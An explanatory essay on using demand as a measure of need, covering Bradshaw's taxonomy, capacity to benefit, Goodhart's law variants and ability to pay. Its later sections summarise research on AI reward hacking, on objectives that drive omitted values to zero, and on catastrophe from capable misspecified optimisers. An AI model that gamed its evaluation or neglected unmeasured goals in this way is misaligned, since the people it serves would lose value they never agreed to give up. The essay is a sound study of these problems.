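# Measuring what people need by what they demand

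## Need, want and demand

Governments, firms and software developers often have to judge what people need, but they can seldom observe it. They can observe what people buy, ask for, queue for, click on or rate highly. Economists call most of this behaviour demand, and many institutions treat a record of it as a measure of need. A health service counts names on a waiting list, a retailer counts sales, a video site counts minutes watched, and the developers of a chat assistant count answers that users approve.

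Demand is cheap to record, and using it to measure need lets people judge their own situation. But the measure misses people who never ask for what they need. And once an institution sets out to raise the recorded figure, the figure can rise without people's lives improving.

The words "need", "want" and "demand" have different meanings in economics, social policy and philosophy, and a hypothetical case helps to separate them. A bus driver of fifty-five has dangerously high blood pressure, and a daily tablet would cut his risk of a stroke. He feels well, dislikes taking medicine and does not intend to start. He also has no insurance and could not afford the monthly cost of the tablets.

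The driver needs the tablets. A need here is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want it or can pay for it. A want is something a person desires, whether or not it would do any good, and the driver does not want the tablets. Demand is a want that someone acts on and, in a market, has the money to pay for, so he has no demand for them either. If a frightening talk with his doctor made him want the tablets, he would still have no demand for them because he could not pay.

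His neighbour, whose blood pressure is normal, buys no tablets either, and nobody reading the pharmacy's sales figures could tell the two men apart. A third man, who every month buys a supplement that does nothing for him, is the only one of the three who appears in the figures.

What people need often differs from what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the eating habits of young children as an everyday example. But needs and wants are not opposites. Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, points out that people both want and need some goods, and that other things, such as an improving but dull book, would be good for a person who neither wants nor needs them.

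Economists measure demand by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for something. This depends on how much money the person has as well as how strongly he wants the thing, so the driver could not show a high willingness to pay for his tablets however frightened he became. Economists also speak of revealed preference, a preference that an observer infers from what a person chooses. When the driver leaves his prescription at the pharmacy, an observer might infer that he would rather keep his money than lower his risk of a stroke. But he might also have left it because he hates pills, cannot afford them or has never understood what they are for. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. Asking the driver would clear up some of the uncertainty, but the observer would have to rely on an answer that the driver can give without sacrificing anything. Both kinds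 of preference are evidence of what he wants, and they are evidence of what he needs only to the extent that he wants it.

A target is what someone wants to bring about, and a proxy is a quantity they measure in its place. Here the target is meeting people's needs, and the proxy is some record of demand, such as sales, applications or clicks.

### Four kinds of social need

The economists' measure is hard to apply to public services, where people usually receive help without paying for it. Bradshaw (1972), in *A taxonomy of social need*, started from that difficulty. He found that British administrators and researchers used four separate definitions of need, often without saying which one they meant.

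Normative need is need as defined by an expert. The expert sets a desirable standard, such as the British Medical Association's standard for an adequate diet, and counts everyone who falls short of it as in need. Bradshaw stressed that this is a value judgement even when it looks like a finding of fact, because calling people needy implies that their condition conflicts with their society's values and ought to change. Experts disagree about standards and revise them, and critics call the approach paternalistic.

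Felt need is what people say they need when asked, and Bradshaw equated it with want. It understates need when people do not know a service exists or do not want to admit they can no longer manage alone. Some observers suspect it also overstates need, because people ask for help they could do without.

Expressed need, which Bradshaw also called "demand", is "felt need turned into action". Waiting lists are the usual measure of it, but they work badly for illness that has not yet produced symptoms, such as the driver's.

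People are in comparative need if they don't receive a service but resemble those who do. Some local health authorities used this method to draw up registers of babies who might need special attention, based on features previously associated with disability, such as a forceps delivery or an older mother. The method can miss need because it takes existing provision as its standard. A district that gets less than its neighbour is in comparative need, but the neighbour may also get too little.

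Bradshaw then marked each definition as present or absent. Four such marks give sixteen possible patterns, but he listed twelve because he held that nobody demands a service without feeling a need for it, which rules out four. This assumption doesn't fully hold in medicine, because a doctor may demand care on a patient's behalf, as Rodriguez Santana, Mason and colleagues note in *Need, demand, supply in health care*. Three of the twelve patterns show how much demand can differ from the other definitions.

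| Normative | Felt | Expressed | Comparative | Bradshaw's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Means-tested benefits that people do not claim |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | A health visitor's call after a birth, when the family does not want it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The less essential kinds of cosmetic surgery |

The bus driver has the same pattern of need as the family that does not want the health visitor. Doctors would say that he needs treatment, and other patients with his readings receive it, but he neither feels the need nor seeks treatment. If he came to feel the need, he would be in the same position as the people who do not claim their benefits. Bradshaw lists stigma, distance, discouraging procedures, ignorance of the service and charges among the reasons such people do not ask, and charges would stop the driver.

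Bradshaw illustrated his taxonomy with a local authority that wants to know how many of its elderly residents need public housing. Its waiting list is the easiest measure to obtain and, in his judgement, the most inadequate. The list still includes people who have since found a home, and it can miss owner-occupiers, recent arrivals and people who refused a first offer, because the authority may turn them away. A sample survey would supply the other three measures, and the authority could then say openly which patterns across all four it will treat as real need. It might, for instance, put people in bad housing who never applied ahead of applicants whose present home already meets the standard. Bradshaw offered the taxonomy as a way to make such choices explicit, leaving the authority to decide.

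### What makes something a need

Philosophers have long disputed whether a "real need" is something a researcher could discover or something an authority decides. The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to do Y". If Mary needs a hat, for example, one can ask what for, and the answer might be to avoid sunburn. On this view a need matters only because of the end it serves, so an arsonist may truly need a match without anyone having a reason to hand him one. Barry admitted that in some central cases, such as health, everyone knows the end without asking, but he still held that "the only interesting questions arise in connection with the ends".

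David Wiggins replied that this conflates two senses of "need". In the instrumental sense, a person can need something for any purpose. In the categorical sense, the meaning of the word fixes the purpose, because a categorical need is for something a human being must have to avoid harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a baby who needs a clean diaper. Anyone who asked "what for?" would learn nothing new from the answer.

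The two sides disagree about whether a claim of need has moral weight of its own. If Barry is right, it adds nothing to a claim about the value of some end, and people should argue about ends. If Wiggins is right, the claim can be a reason for action as it stands. The health economist Anthony Culyer (2001) takes the instrumental side for a practical reason. In *Equity*, he objects that people who merely assert a need take for granted what somebody ought to check. Someone who says "Anthony needs open-heart surgery" assumes that surgery is the right treatment, that the risk is worth running, and that Anthony wants a longer life, perhaps of lower quality.

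This disagreement matters less for measuring need than it first appears. Barry and Wiggins could both accept that the driver needs his tablets because he would probably come to harm without them. They would disagree only about whether "to avoid harm" is a separate premise or part of the meaning of "need".

The word "probably" causes more trouble. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, spells out Wiggins's test roughly as follows: a person needs a thing if he has it in every realistic future in which he escapes harm. In some realistic futures the driver never takes a tablet and never has a stroke, so strictly he does not need the medicine. By the same reasoning, nobody needs a seatbelt or a vaccine. Colton also describes someone who wakes at sunset in a desert, in shorts and a T-shirt, with a dangerously cold night coming. A campfire, warm clothes or a vehicle would save him. He does not have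 the same one in every future in which he survives, so on Wiggins's test he needs none of them in particular.

In his own account, Colton compares how a person's life would go with the thing and without it, against some threshold for a satisfactory life. Where chance plays a part, he compares expected quality of life. This account handles the seatbelt and desert examples, and it fits the driver. It also explains why need is hard to observe, since a need is a difference between two courses of events and only one of them will happen.

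Philosophers distinguish a need from its satisfiers, the particular things that would meet it. Two people may both need recreation, but one meets the need with music while the other has to walk in the mountains. Demand is always for a satisfier. If sales of one blood-pressure drug fall by half, the patients may have recovered, died, run out of money or switched to another drug, and the sales figure is the same in each case.

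Philosophers have proposed several tests for deciding which harms are serious enough to count. Harry Frankfurt thought a need has moral force if it rests on a desire that the person cannot shake off, such as an addiction, or if it does not depend on desire at all, such as a sick person's need for medicine. Other needs exist only because of a desire that the person could give up, and Frankfurt wrote of someone with such a need that "his need for it is his own concoction" (quoted by Fardell). David Braybrooke asked what people must have to carry out the social roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. His list runs from food, water and rest to companionship, education, recreation and freedom from harassment. Len Doyal and Ian Gough asked what anyone must have to take part in any form of life. They identified two basic needs, physical health and the mental competence to deliberate and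 choose. They then drew up a longer list of intermediate needs, such as clean water, protective housing and economic security, for which social scientists can find statistics.

The driver's tablets clearly pass all three tests, but the tests can disagree about an addict's drug. Frankfurt would count the craving as a need, while on Doyal and Gough's approach the drug would count only if going without it damaged the addict's health or judgement. The choice of test therefore affects how much of recorded demand counts as need.

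Sceptics suspect that such lists only record what a society has come to expect. People once thought of refrigerators, central heating and internet access as things to want, and many now call them needs. Part of the answer is that the things that satisfy needs have changed while the underlying needs have not. David Miller goes further and accepts that some needs depend on the society. On his view, people everywhere need food, but they need literacy only where a decent life requires it. Fardell makes the opposite objection, that a minimal, universal list leaves out needs that come from a person's own deep commitments, such as those to a vocation or a community. If there are such needs, what a person persistently pursues may be better evidence of them than any expert's standard. Demand has less of an advantage if needs are defined more narrowly, as needs for things that keep a person from serious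 harm.

### Capacity to benefit

Health services have to define need in a way that can guide a budget, and the instrumental reading suits that purpose. *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* describes need in this sense as a relation between a person, a treatment and a benefit. A patient needs a treatment only if the patient's present health falls short of some goal and the treatment would move the patient towards it. Much of health economics shortens this to say that needing care means having the capacity to benefit from it. Rodriguez Santana and colleagues adopt that definition and build it on a framework that Culyer and Adam Wagstaff published in 1993.

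Capacity to benefit is the difference between how healthy a person would be over some period with care and how healthy the same person would be without it. Culyer insists on this with-and-without comparison, which also structures Colton's account of need in general. If the driver can expect eighteen years of full health without the tablets and twenty with them, his capacity to benefit is two years. Culyer then defines the need itself as the spending required to use up that capacity. If the tablets cost £100 a year, the driver's need is £2,000. Another patient who would gain ten years from the same £2,000 would have the same need but five times the capacity to benefit. Culyer and Wagstaff (1992), in *Need, equity and equality in health and health care*, therefore treated distributing care by need and by capacity to benefit as two different principles, and argued that each leads to anomalies.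 Rodriguez Santana and colleagues leave out the spending step and call the capacity itself the need.

Either version of the definition has an odd result. Culyer asks the reader to picture a whole population in a parade, with the people who could gain most from care at the front. Everyone is in need except those at the back, who could gain nothing from care. That group includes the perfectly healthy and also patients with a fatal disease that no treatment can cure, slow or ease.

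Culyer accepts this and holds that ill health and need are different things. He contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Norman Daniels, for whom need depends on how far illness has narrowed a person's opportunities, so that someone can need care that would do nothing for them. Ordinary usage seems closer to Daniels's view. Culyer later grants, in *Efficiency, equity and equality in health and health care* (2015), that people most commonly take need to mean poor health itself.

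Rodriguez Santana and colleagues soften the result in two ways. They count supportive care as health care, so an incurable patient whom nurses can help still needs it. They also separate the need for health, which the incurable patient has in full, from the need for health care. Their definition still has some strange consequences. When researchers invent a treatment for a disease that had none, the need for health care rises immediately, although nobody has become sicker. The definition also excludes care that is known to be poor value for money, so a large enough price cut could mean that thousands of people need, in this sense, a drug that nobody needed before. A need for health may also require something other than medicine. Davies (2023), in *Medical need and health need*, describes family doctors in parts of the United Kingdom who can prescribe help with winter energy bills to people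 with certain lung conditions.

A different repair brings the severity of the illness back into the measure. Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, argues that health need must combine at least two quantities, the shortfall in a person's health and the capacity to benefit, and that the combination may have no exact size. Anna has a spinal injury that will leave her paralysed from the waist down without treatment, which would cure her completely. Ben has severe schizophrenia, which treatment could ease only slightly. Measured in years of full health, Anna's shortfall and capacity to benefit are both 20, while Ben's are 50 and 5. Suppose the best possible formula makes their needs equal. Charles has Anna's injury and a bruised shoulder as well, so his need is very slightly greater than hers. If Anna's and Ben's needs were exactly equal, Charles would have to rank ahead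 of Ben because of the bruise. Herlitz finds that hard to believe and concludes that two needs can sometimes be unequal without either being greater. A defender of exact rankings could answer that the bruise does put Charles ahead, and that this looks absurd only because nobody can judge the two cases so finely. On either view, a planner with complete information about both patients might be unable to rank them.

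Definitions of this kind also affect how closely demand could match need. Unmet need is need that does not show up as use of a service, and Rodriguez Santana and colleagues distinguish several kinds. If nobody had ever measured the driver's blood pressure, his unmet need would be unperceived. Because he knows about his condition and refuses treatment, they would call it chosen. People can choose to leave a need unmet even with perfect information, so in their view need and demand might not match completely even in a well-run system with free care. In *Equality of what in health policy?*, Culyer compared willingness to pay with three meanings of need (ill health, capacity to benefit, and the resources that would exhaust that capacity) and found that, as rules for sharing out care, all four generally conflict with one another.

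### Goodhart's law

Demand is still a natural proxy for need. People who need something usually notice, want it and try to get it, and their attempts leave a record, whereas nobody can record how their lives would have gone otherwise. It is unclear how long the connection between need and demand lasts once somebody relies on it to measure need.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote in a paper on British monetary policy that a regularity seen in past statistics tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. Two decades later Keith Hoskin, writing on accountability, gave Goodhart's name to a general claim about measures that become targets. Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities, then supplied the familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to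 be a good measure." Here "target" means a figure that people have orders or incentives to reach, which is close to the opposite of the sense defined earlier. In Strathern's sense, the proxy has become the target.

Goodhart's version states a tendency in a relationship between quantities, while Strathern's covers measures of every kind and has no exceptions. The commentary *goodhart as epistemologist* stresses that Goodhart was not objecting to targets in general, and could hardly have done so in his job. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, adds that the law concerns real regularities, not coincidences in the data, but that these regularities depend heavily on the institutions in place when the figures were collected.

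Bradshaw's waiting list shows how that could affect demand as a measure of need. While the list is used only to allocate houses, its length loosely tracks housing need, though it includes some outdated names and omits some people in need. If the government began to fund each authority according to the length of its list, officials would have a reason to keep the outdated names and to encourage applications from people who are already well housed. The list would grow, and its length would become a less reliable measure of housing need.

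The bus driver's absence from the pharmacy's figures is a different kind of error, because nobody had put pressure on those figures. The failures that do come from pressure also differ from one another. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that people apply Goodhart's name to several distinct ways in which pushing on a metric stops helping or starts to do harm. They argue that loose terminology has hidden the differences, which are easier to see in a formal model of a proxy and its target.

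## How optimising a measure loses its target

Suppose a council decides how much home help to give its elderly residents by the number of hours they ask for. Let D be the hours a resident asks for and N the hours that would meet her needs. The gap between them is W, so that

D = N + W.

If a resident needs seven hours and asks for ten, the gap, W, is 3. If the resident is too proud to ask for any, W is −7. The equation is true by definition once both quantities are on the same scale, so what matters is how W varies. When someone is choosing among products or services rather than people, N is the need each one would meet.

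Goodhart's law, in the strict sense, covers only errors that appear or grow because somebody acts on the measure. The proud resident's gap and the bus driver's absence from the pharmacy's figures are examples of mismeasurement, because they exist whether or not anyone acts on the figures. An algorithm that ranks patients by their past health costs has the same fault if some groups get less care than others when they are equally ill. Goodhart's law does apply if the council starts to pay care agencies for every hour that residents request, because the agencies will then encourage larger requests and W will grow.

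The council can correct for mismeasurement by visiting a sample of residents and comparing what they ask for with what they need. But a survey from before the new payments can't show how much the payments will inflate requests.

### Selecting cases by demand

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. The first two can arise when someone only selects cases with a high D, without changing them.

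The regressional variant occurs whenever W varies from case to case. Picking the highest values of D picks residents with great needs, but it also picks residents with large gaps. Suppose that N and W are independent, that each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that 0 stands for the average resident. A resident with D = 4 could have N = 4 and W = 0, or N = 0 and W = 4, but either would take one very rare value. The likeliest split is N = 2 and W = 2, and her expected need is 2. The general formula is

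expected N given D = D × Var(N) / (Var(N) + Var(W)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If W has a standard deviation of 3, its variance is 9, and the expected need of a resident with D = 4 drops to 4 × 1/10 = 0.4. Most of what made her request so large was not need.

Selecting by D still helps in both cases, since a resident with D = 8 has twice the expected need of one with D = 4. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable, because every inexact measure has it. It is also the easiest to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which uses the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, suggests applying Bayes' theorem, which here means discounting each score by the formula above. The discount corrects the estimate of need, but it changes the order of the residents only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a resident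 with D = 1 on a reliable form, where W has a standard deviation of 1, has an expected need of 0.5. She should come ahead of a resident with D = 4 on the unreliable form, whose expected need is 0.4.

Hospital programmes for very frequent patients run into this problem. One in Camden, New Jersey, enrolled adults with at least two chronic conditions and at least two hospital stays in the previous six months. Some such patients have lasting needs, while others have just had a bad six months, so the group's hospital use would tend to fall afterwards even without help, an effect called regression to the mean. The Dutch team running a similar trial, the *Hotspotters Project*, expected this and added a control period of two to eight months before the intervention to detect it.

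In Camden, researchers randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. They found no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days, according to the review *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*. A before-and-after comparison would have credited the programme with any fall due to regression to the mean, but the randomised trial avoided this error because both groups regress. The null result does not show that the patients had little need. Staff carried out the planned home and office visits less than 30% of the time, partly because many patients had no stable housing or telephone. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) found fewer readmissions among patients who participated more, although these patients may differ from the others in ways the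 analysis missed.

In the extremal variant, the cases with the highest D are unlike those in which anyone studied the link between D and N. A water company might find that households using more water generally contain more people who need to drink and wash, but that the households using the most have swimming pools or burst pipes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The company may have fitted too simple a curve to data from ordinary homes, or the relationship may change beyond some point, as it does when a pipe bursts. *Embedded Agency* compares going from the regressional to the extremal variant with going from interpolation to extrapolation. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be sudden.

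### Acting on demand

The causal variant arises when someone intervenes to raise D. People who have time to cook tend to buy vegetables and eat well, so a researcher looking for well-fed households could sensibly pick those that buy the most vegetables. But if a shop halves the price of carrots, households with no time to cook may buy more of them and throw them away, which raises sales without changing diets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, choosing answers for their length need not make them better.

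The shop raised the measure directly, but an intervention can also break the link at an intermediate step. If doctors refer frail patients for home help, the number of referrals is a guide to frailty until the council tells doctors to refer everyone over eighty. An intervention can instead act on a cause shared by the measure and the target. Giving everyone more time to cook would raise vegetable sales and improve diets, yet sales would become a poorer guide to who eats well, because households would differ less in the cooking time that linked the two. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the overall outcome in such a case need not be worse. They also stress that these causal effects can occur without any misunderstanding. For example, a builder with a perfect model of the wind will still slow it down by putting up too many windmills.

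The adversarial variant arises when other people pursue their own goals. Sometimes they exploit a measure that the council would have used anyway. A care agency that knows the largest requests get priority can look for clients who habitually ask for more than they need. In other cases the council creates the motive by paying for a higher figure, as with the waiting list whose length decides an authority's funding. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, which they treat as doubtful, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The agency and the cobra breeders both act through the other three variants, since they either select cases with a large W or do something that makes W larger.

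### When more selection stops helping

With the normal distributions of the worked case, selecting more strictly on demand always raises the average need of those selected, but by less than it raises their demand. Whether this holds for other distributions depends mainly on their tails, which describe how often extreme values occur. Adult height has thin tails, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average, while book sales have heavy tails, with a few titles selling thousands of times the average.

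El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out the consequences for several distributions. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy, or D = N + W in the notation used here. To represent optimisation pressure, they keep only the top fraction of cases by D and shrink that fraction. They ask whether N and D still rise together among the cases that remain, and what the expected need is. All their theorems except the last assume that N and W are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption for two families of distributions. One line of their set-up adds the discrepancy to the measure instead of the goal, but their proofs use D = N + W. The last two results in the table are theirs.

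| Need (N) | Gap (W) | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent of N | Expected need levels off |
| Normal | Normal, independent of N | Expected need keeps rising, while the correlation fades very slowly |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent of N | Expected need rises, then falls back to the average for all cases |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent of N | D becomes an almost perfect guide to N |
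| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail, independent of N | N and D become negatively correlated |
| Exponential, running downwards from 0 | Power law, with thicker tails where N is lower | Expected need falls without limit |
| Normal | Normal, related to N but with a smaller variance | Expected need keeps rising, while the correlation fades to zero |
| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, with the largest gaps where N is small | Expected need falls to zero |

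The exponential distribution is the boundary between distributions of W for which more selection pressure helps and those for which it doesn't. Suppose that needs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that W is exponential with an average of 0.1. Once the cut-off for D passes 1, no resident can qualify on need alone. Raising the cut-off further reduces every resident's chance of qualifying by the same factor, whatever their need, so the mix of needs among those who qualify stays the same. Their expected need stays at about 0.9. If W averages 1, it stays at about 0.58, only slightly above the 0.5 that the council would get by choosing residents at random.

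A power law has a heavier tail, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume one with finite variance. If the cut-off is 100 and no need exceeds 1, every successful applicant must have a gap of at least 99. A resident with no need is then almost as likely to qualify as the neediest one. The council loses what it gained from milder selection, and the average need of the people it selects falls back to the overall average. This is no worse than a lottery, so "harmful" here only means worse than using a lower cut-off.

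A high correlation between need and demand can give little protection against this when the gaps are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can then be counterproductive to keep less than about the top 49% of cases if the correlation is 0.9, or the top 14% if it is 0.99. Keeping the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. With normal distributions, the council could be far more selective. At a correlation of 0.98, their approximation implies that N and D stay usefully related until the council keeps fewer than about one case in 185,000, while the limit under the heavy-tailed rule would be the top 20%. Heavy tails don't always set such a strict limit, though. In one of their numerical examples, where both N and W followed power laws, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

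Need and demand are often related in ways that break the independence assumption. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi's result implies that expected need is D multiplied by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of N, b the variance of W and c the covariance between them. With c = 0, this is the formula from the worked case. They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the fraction positive. Without it, if a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, a resident with D = 4 has an expected need of −0.67, which is below average. But here D and N are negatively correlated across the whole population. The measure was wrong before anyone selected by it, so this is mismeasurement and not Goodhart's law.

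Dependence between N and W is most harmful when the largest gaps occur where need is lowest. If useful health products sell steadily, while useless ones usually sell badly but occasionally become a craze, the best-seller list will consist mostly of crazes. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, W averages zero and has the same variance at every level of N, so the usual checks for bias and noise would not detect a problem. Only the thickness of the tail differs, yet expected need still falls without limit. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful example, however, expected need falls faster when the tail of W is thinner. A heavy tail is therefore a warning sign, but how quickly expected need falls also depends on how N and W are related.

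The two papers use the same names for different outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further pressure is useless and strong when it is harmful. They identify the harmful case by a negative correlation among the selected cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) mostly classify the effect by where expected need ends up. They call it benign if need still reaches its maximum although the correlation fades to zero, weak if need stays short of its maximum, and strong if need falls to its minimum. The council that ended up back at the average is a strong case under the 2024 definition and a weak one under the 2025 definition.

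El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users come to like whatever it has shown them. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm underestimated this effect but otherwise matched the goal, and the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The highest score any version achieved on the goal was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the simulation as suggestive and not as evidence about real platforms.

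*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance which of these situations they are in. Nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so they can't work out the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure. The paper concludes that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems and that developers should limit how hard they optimise. The premise seems right, and it applies to councils too, since a survey of a few hundred residents will contain few of the extreme cases that matter. The conclusion needs more support, because a tail of unknown weight may still be light.

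### Effort that moves to what counts

A supplier whose income depends on D can act to raise D as well as select. Suppose it has 10 units of effort. Each unit of effort on help raises both N and D by 1. Each unit on appeal, such as packaging and advertising, raises D by 3 but lowers N by 0.5, perhaps because customers buy the product instead of something better.

| Use of 10 units | Change in D | Change in N | Change in W |
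|---|---|---|---|
| All on help | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| All on appeal | +30 | −5 | +35 |

A supplier that maximises D puts all its resources into appeal. A researcher might not have foreseen this from earlier sales figures. If suppliers had so far differed only in how much help they offered, D and N would have risen together one for one, and the researcher would have called D a perfect measure.

The supplier's choice depends only on whether a unit of appeal or a unit of help adds more to D. If appeal added 0.9 to D instead of 3, the supplier would put everything into help, however little it cared about its customers. This is the best argument for trusting demand where customers buy often and can judge what they get.

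Need can suffer even when appeal does no damage of its own. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, of which the employer can measure only some. Their leading example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop work on curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression to drill the skills in the tests. In the model, the worker divides effort between the tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. If only the first of two tasks is measurable and the employer wants some effort on both, the best bonus rate is

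(B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task is worth to the employer. The C terms describe how quickly effort gets harder for the worker as they do more, and C₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes work on the other harder. The worker's dislike of risk, r, and the noise in the measure, σ², make the bonus smaller. The numerator determines whether there should be a bonus. Suppose B₁ is 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. If B₂ is 1, the employer should offer a bonus. If B₂ is 2, the best bonus is zero, and above that the employer would do better to penalise measured performance, even though that performance is valuable.

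Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he attends to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and more time on one task leaves less for the other, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. This depends on their assumption that people will willingly do some work without a bonus. Similarly, a home-care agency that the council pays by the hours its clients request loses money whenever it teaches a client to wash and dress without help.

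Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI systems. They prove that a system trained partly on an evaluation puts too little effort into the aspects of quality that the evaluation leaves out. They expect the problem to grow as systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 20 tools give at least 210. The proof assumes that the evaluation influences the system beyond what the designer wants, so the severity of the neglect in practice depends on how large that influence is.

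Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result about goals that the objective omits. They consider a world with several features that people value, limited resources to provide them, and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the system settles into a stable state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the system could take more resources from it and use them for one that the objective includes.

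Their example is a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 on each of the first two and 7 on each of the others, for a total of 16. The designers tell an algorithm to maximise revenue and engagement quality only. At first this improves the balance between the four features, and if the algorithm raises both targets equally, the total peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. The algorithm then keeps going until revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are at 0, and the total is about 14. Early results would have looked like a success, because the objective and the total rose together.

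The final loss in this example is small because no feature can fall very far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete objective eventually leaves people arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or very bad. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The first condition typically holds when each feature matters less the more of it people already have. The second is less certain for public services, where a law or professional standard may set a minimum for things that nobody measures.

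Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar result about an AI system's abilities. They give conditions under which a system that pursues a fixed and imperfect objective does great harm if it is capable enough, but improves on the starting point if its abilities are limited by the right amount. Random behaviour is safe in their model, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. They assume that almost any drastic rearrangement of the world would be much worse than the present. The assumption is plausible for a system powerful enough to carry one out, but a shop that maximises its sales has no such power, so it can do much less harm with the same kind of objective.

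## Ability to pay

A shop that maximises its sales serves its customers according to what they can spend. People who cannot pay do not appear in its sales figures. Ability to pay also affects the figures for people who do buy, because what they offer for something depends on how much they would miss the money.

### What an offer of money measures

Suppose a treatment would raise a person's well-being by an amount b, and write u(y) for the well-being she gets from an income of y. The most she would pay is the sum m that leaves her exactly as well off as she was without the treatment:

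u(y − m) + b = u(y).

If m is small compared with her income, paying it costs her about m × u′(y). Here u′(y) is the marginal utility of money, the well-being that one more unit of money would bring her. Setting this cost equal to the benefit gives

m ≈ b / u′(y).

A person's willingness to pay for something is roughly its benefit to them divided by their marginal utility of money. An extra pound usually matters less to people who already have more, so richer people tend to offer more for the same benefit.

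A common assumption is that well-being rises with the natural logarithm of income y, so that u′(y) = 1/y and the most a person would pay for a benefit b is m ≈ b × y. People would then pay about 1% of their income for a benefit of 0.01, which is about 100 for someone with an income of 10,000 and about 1,000 for someone with 100,000. If the poorer person's benefit were five times as large, they would still offer only about 490, using the exact formula m = y(1 − e^(−b)). A clinic that sold its last appointment to the higher bidder would therefore treat the richer person, who would benefit only a fifth as much.

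The distortion gets worse as the stakes rise, because people can't pay more than they have. The richer person would pay 10,000 for a benefit of about 0.105. The poorer person couldn't pay more than that even for a treatment that would save his life.

If we set the scale by what people on average incomes offer, the W in D = N + W is negative for the poor and positive for the rich. Demand therefore understates what the poor need and overstates what the rich need, which is a measurement error rather than an example of Goodhart's law.

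The argument works only if one person's gain in well-being can be compared with another's, which many twentieth-century economists denied. But anyone who rejects such comparisons also cannot treat a larger offer as a sign of greater need.

### Gains that could compensate

Governments introduce the same distortion into their decisions when they add up what people would pay. In *Antitrust's Normative Economic Theory Needs a Reboot*, Glick, Lozada and Bush (2024) trace the practice to Alfred Marshall. In 1890 Marshall defined consumer surplus as the difference between what a buyer would pay for something and what the buyer actually pays, and he thought a nation was better off when the total was larger. One drawback was that this could favour policies that hurt some people. Economists retreated for a time to Vilfredo Pareto's stricter standard, under which a change is an improvement only if it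 benefits someone and harms nobody, but hardly any policy meets that standard.

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks then proposed a looser test. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. Suppose a new road raises the well-being of the person with 100,000 by 0.01 and lowers that of the person with 10,000 by 0.05, perhaps because it cuts off his bus route. She would pay about 1,000 for the road, and about 510 would make up for his loss. The road passes, although it destroys five times as much well-being as it creates. If she paid him 600, both would be better off than before, but the test doesn't require her to.

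Cost-benefit analysis, which finance ministries use to appraise projects and regulations, usually rests on this test. Coyle, Fabian and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time to reboot welfare economics?*, write that it has dominated applied economics since the 1980s and that many people came to see it as objective. But Glick and colleagues quote the economist E. J. Mishan, who held that nobody who proposed such tests meant them to settle a decision alone.

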